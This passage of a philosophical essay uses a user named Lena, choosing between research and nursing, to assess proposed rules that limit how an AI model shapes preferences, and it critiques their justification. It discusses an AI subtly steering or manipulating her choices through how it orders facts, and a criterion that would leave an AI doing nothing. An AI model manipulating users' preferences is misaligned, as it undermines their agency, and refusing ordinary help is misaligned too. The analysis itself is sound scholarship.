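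An assistant that drew distinctions like this would help Lena work out what she values without pushing her towards either career. If its conversations reliably ended with her valuing the city more, the condition would no longer be met once she noticed the pattern. But the condition depends on her own expectations, so it can't rule out a push she doesn't expect.

### Keep her factual errors from growing

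In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran treat a person's preferences as something that changes over many interactions with an AI. The AI tries to increase her "true experienced well-being", as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that respect five constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires | What it might mean for Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her short-term wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | The assistant doesn't feed ambitions that keep clashing with her commitment to her mother |
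| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she doesn't wish too strongly that things had gone differently | Lena in five years doesn't regret the choice |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone otherwise | One conversation doesn't turn a mild wish to stay into a longing to go |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors don't grow | She doesn't come away with a worse estimate of her chance of finishing |
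| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it protects her options | It suggests asking for a year's leave before resigning |

The makers could adopt epistemic integrity alone, since it is the least controversial of the five. Kanwal and Tran write it like this:

> 𝔼[ℰ(b⁽ʲ⁾ₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(b⁽ʲ⁾ₜ) for all b⁽ʲ⁾ in 𝓑ᵤₚ

b⁽ʲ⁾ₜ is one of Lena's beliefs at time t, such as her estimate of how many trainees finish. The set 𝓑ᵤₚ contains the beliefs that influence what she wants. ℰ measures how far a belief is from what the evidence supports, and 𝔼 is the average over the ways she might respond to the assistant's next step. For all beliefs in the set, the expected error after that step must be no larger than the error now, so the assistant can't make up for misleading her about the training by correcting her about rents.

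Suppose the evidence shows that 70% of trainees finish, Lena thinks it is 50%, and we measure error by squaring the difference. Her error is 0.2², or 0.04. The assistant is considering telling her a story about a trainee who struggled and then qualified. The story is equally likely to raise her estimate to 70%, with no error, or lower it to 40%, with an error of 0.09. The expected error is 0.045, which is more than her current 0.04, so the constraint rules the story out, even though it would make her estimate exactly right half the time.

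The constraint also slightly restricts the order in which the assistant can present facts. If hearing that the first year is lonely would make Lena overestimate how many nurses regret the move, the assistant would have to say in the same message that most would do it again. Otherwise her error would grow after that message, even if the next one corrected it.

But the constraint leaves most of the assistant's influence in place. Lena can want different things depending on whether she hears about her mother or the disease last, even if her beliefs are accurate both times. An assistant can also comply by saying nothing about her mother, provided Lena's beliefs about her mother get no worse, or by saying nothing while a man drinks petrol. Kanwal and Tran say that a system may also reduce errors where the evidence is reliable, but their inequality doesn't require it. They limit the inequality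 to factual error and exclude moral disagreement, so it couldn't be used to conclude that Lena minds loneliness too much.

Kanwal and Tran call their formal account a sketch and report no experiment on it. They cite their earlier research, which found that inaccurate folk theories shaped students' preferences about education and that correcting those beliefs changed the preferences. That research supports the idea that factual errors affect what people want, but it doesn't show that an AI following the constraint would protect anyone.

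The other four constraints would restrict the assistant more, but the makers would have to specify many of the details themselves. Bounded influence, for instance, compares Lena's preferences with a baseline. Suppose she would end at 0.45 if she talked to nobody and at 0.60 if she talked to a careers adviser. An assistant that leaves her at 0.60 has moved her by 0.15 relative to the first baseline and not at all relative to the second. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on context, and that in education it might be a human tutor.

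A very cautious rule doesn't help either. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion from Carroll and colleagues that allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes, so an AI following the criterion would often do nothing, and Lena would get no answer to her question.

### Aim at values she would call wiser

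A more ambitious rule would have the assistant help Lena towards better values, where people like her, rather than its makers, define "better". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, which is only a practical matter, but may also want a place that allows an intimate conversation, which reflects a value. They consider one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with something else.

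Lena might say that she values living near her mother. The assistant would ask what she pays attention to when she acts on that value, and she might answer that her mother should never have to face a problem alone. If she decided that this was why she valued living nearby, she could base her choice on that instead, and a reliable carer and frequent visits might be enough. She would have less reason to find the new value alien because it grew out of one she already had.

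But another conversation could lead the other way. The assistant might ask what she values about medical research, and she might realize that she cares most about helping sick people she has come to know. That would favor nursing. Both changes look like gains in wisdom, and the assistant's questions would help determine which one she made.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested their method on 500 people broadly representative of the United States. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, interviewed them about how a chatbot should answer one of three questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and wrote a card describing each person's value. Participants then read stories about people who moved from one value to another and said whether the people in the stories had become wiser. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the resulting map of values was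 fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had named them as experts. Values from nurses who had already moved to a city might rise in the same way.

The results show that people liked the process, but not that advice based on it would improve anyone's life. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the method open to the model's biases. They found only one small loop in the participants' judgments, but a loop can appear only if the stories run in a circle, so GPT-4's choice of stories may explain some of that consistency. Participants were also about as likely to pick a value that came from a different question (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord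 and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that many were too general to help with a particular decision, such as whether Lena should leave.

All three researchers also helped write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a broader proposal for AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value". A simple ranking of preferences can show that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so from ambition or because of social pressure. A thick model would represent that difference. It would define what sort of thing counts as a value without prescribing which values people should have, much as a grammar defines what counts as a sentence.

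Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to build such a model. It can admit only certain kinds of criteria, such as those that people see as part of living well. It can require a connection with real practices or choices, which rules out slogans. It can test whether a value holds up across different people and situations, as honesty tends to. Or it can require each new value to improve on an old one, which is how the stories about wisdom work. When Lena says "I want to do something important", an assistant with a model like this would ask whether she meant prestige, patients or difficult problems, rather than assume she wanted the most prestigious job.

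Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They also leave open how to tell whether an AI is giving someone genuine moral help or subtly manipulating her. The makers of Lena's assistant would need to answer that question before they could rely on this rule.

### Who justifies the rule?

The makers could combine several of these rules, but they would still have to explain why Lena should accept the combination. Joe Carlsmith asks the same question about any procedure for idealizing a person. He considers justifying the procedure by the person's actual attitudes, by the attitudes she would have once idealized, or by something independent of her attitudes.

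Of the procedures that don't refer to Lena's attitudes, the most attractive is to give her all the information. But the assistant also has to arrange that information, and the facts don't determine how. One maker might have it present the facts in the order in which they would affect her, finishing with what nurses say five years on. Another might have it start with the most certain facts and finish with her mother's probable need for care. Both rules sound neutral, but Lena could end up wanting different things depending on which rule the assistant follows. Borrowing methods from science wouldn't remove the arbitrariness. We trust those methods because people have used them to find truths that anyone could check, and a subjectivist thinks there is no independent truth about which career is better for Lena.

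Letting Lena choose the rule seems to fit subjectivism better. However, she may be as torn about how to decide as she is about the careers, and her answer might depend on her mood that evening. She might also choose badly. If she asked to hear only from nurses who had stayed at home, the rule would keep her ignorant, and if her request settled what counted as a good procedure, nobody could criticize it. Carlsmith also asks why a wish about how to form one's wants should outrank the wants themselves.

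Saying that Lena wouldn't choose that rule if she knew more is circular, because her choice would depend on how she learned more and in what order, which the rule was meant to settle. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one people would choose under the best voting system. Requiring only that Lena approve of a procedure after going through it is too weak a test, because conditioning that made her love long days at a screen might also make her grateful for the conditioning.

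Carlsmith allows that different procedures might lead to the same result, in which case the choice between them would hardly matter. The assistant will warn the man about the petrol under any sensible rule. The makers need to justify their choice of rule for cases like Lena's, where different rules may lead to different results.

Enoch argues that if a watch's reading determined the time, nobody would have the usual reason to improve the watch. His argument applies to the assistant's makers too. If they say that their way of ordering the facts leads people to choose what is better for them, they are treating a person's good as something the right order helps her detect. On a full-information account, what she wants once informed determines her good, so her good can't also be the standard for choosing how to inform her. "True experienced well-being" in *Constructive Alignment* has the same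 problem, because a full-information theorist couldn't use it to choose between two accurate presentations without assuming another theory of what is good for Lena.

Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about attempts to clean up people's preferences. They ask what counts as "full information" and say the answer has to come from normative judgments outside the preferences themselves. Their own rule needs such judgments too, since someone has to say what makes one value an improvement on another. They openly take a stance on that, which is more candid than calling the rule neutral, but a subjectivist would still ask what justifies the stance.

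The rule against growing factual errors is easier to justify. Sobel argues that informed wants respond to what the options are really like. This gives subjectivists a reason to rule out false pictures of either career without deciding which career is better. But neither this reason nor the rule favors one accurate presentation over another.

### Respect instead of accuracy

The makers could justify a rule by what the assistant owes Lena, without claiming that the rule brings her closer to her good. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would help a patient still needs the patient's consent. Similarly, because the decision is Lena's, the assistant should let her question it, show her what it has omitted and tell her when her answer depends on the order in which it presents the information.

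Appealing to respect avoids Enoch's objection to subjectivism about a person's good. What is morally right and what is good for someone are different questions, so a subjectivist about Lena's good can consistently think that steering her would be wrong for some other reason. Respect also explains why mentioning the disease last to sell a training course is wrong. Even if neither career is better for Lena, the seller has used her decision for its own purposes. Someone who thinks that moral requirements also depend on informed wants still faces the objection, since Enoch would ask why those wants need idealizing.

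The makers would still have to say what respect requires. *HumanAgencyBench* treats some unsolicited counterarguments as manipulation, but a good friend might offer one, and Lena might be annoyed later if the assistant hadn't. She might also ask the assistant to choose for her, and the makers would have to decide whether it should respect that request or leave the choice to her. Leaving people alone does not always protect their agency, either. Kanwal and Tran point out that someone with an addiction may need intervention to preserve hers.

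Even with a clear account of respect, we would know only how the assistant should treat Lena, not which career is good for her. Suppose it answers all her questions, lists what it hasn't covered, and lets her toss a fair coin to decide the order of the information. She finishes at 0.68 and moves to the city. She has no complaint against the assistant, but if she would have finished at 0.32 had the coin landed the other way, it may still be indeterminate whether moving was good for her.
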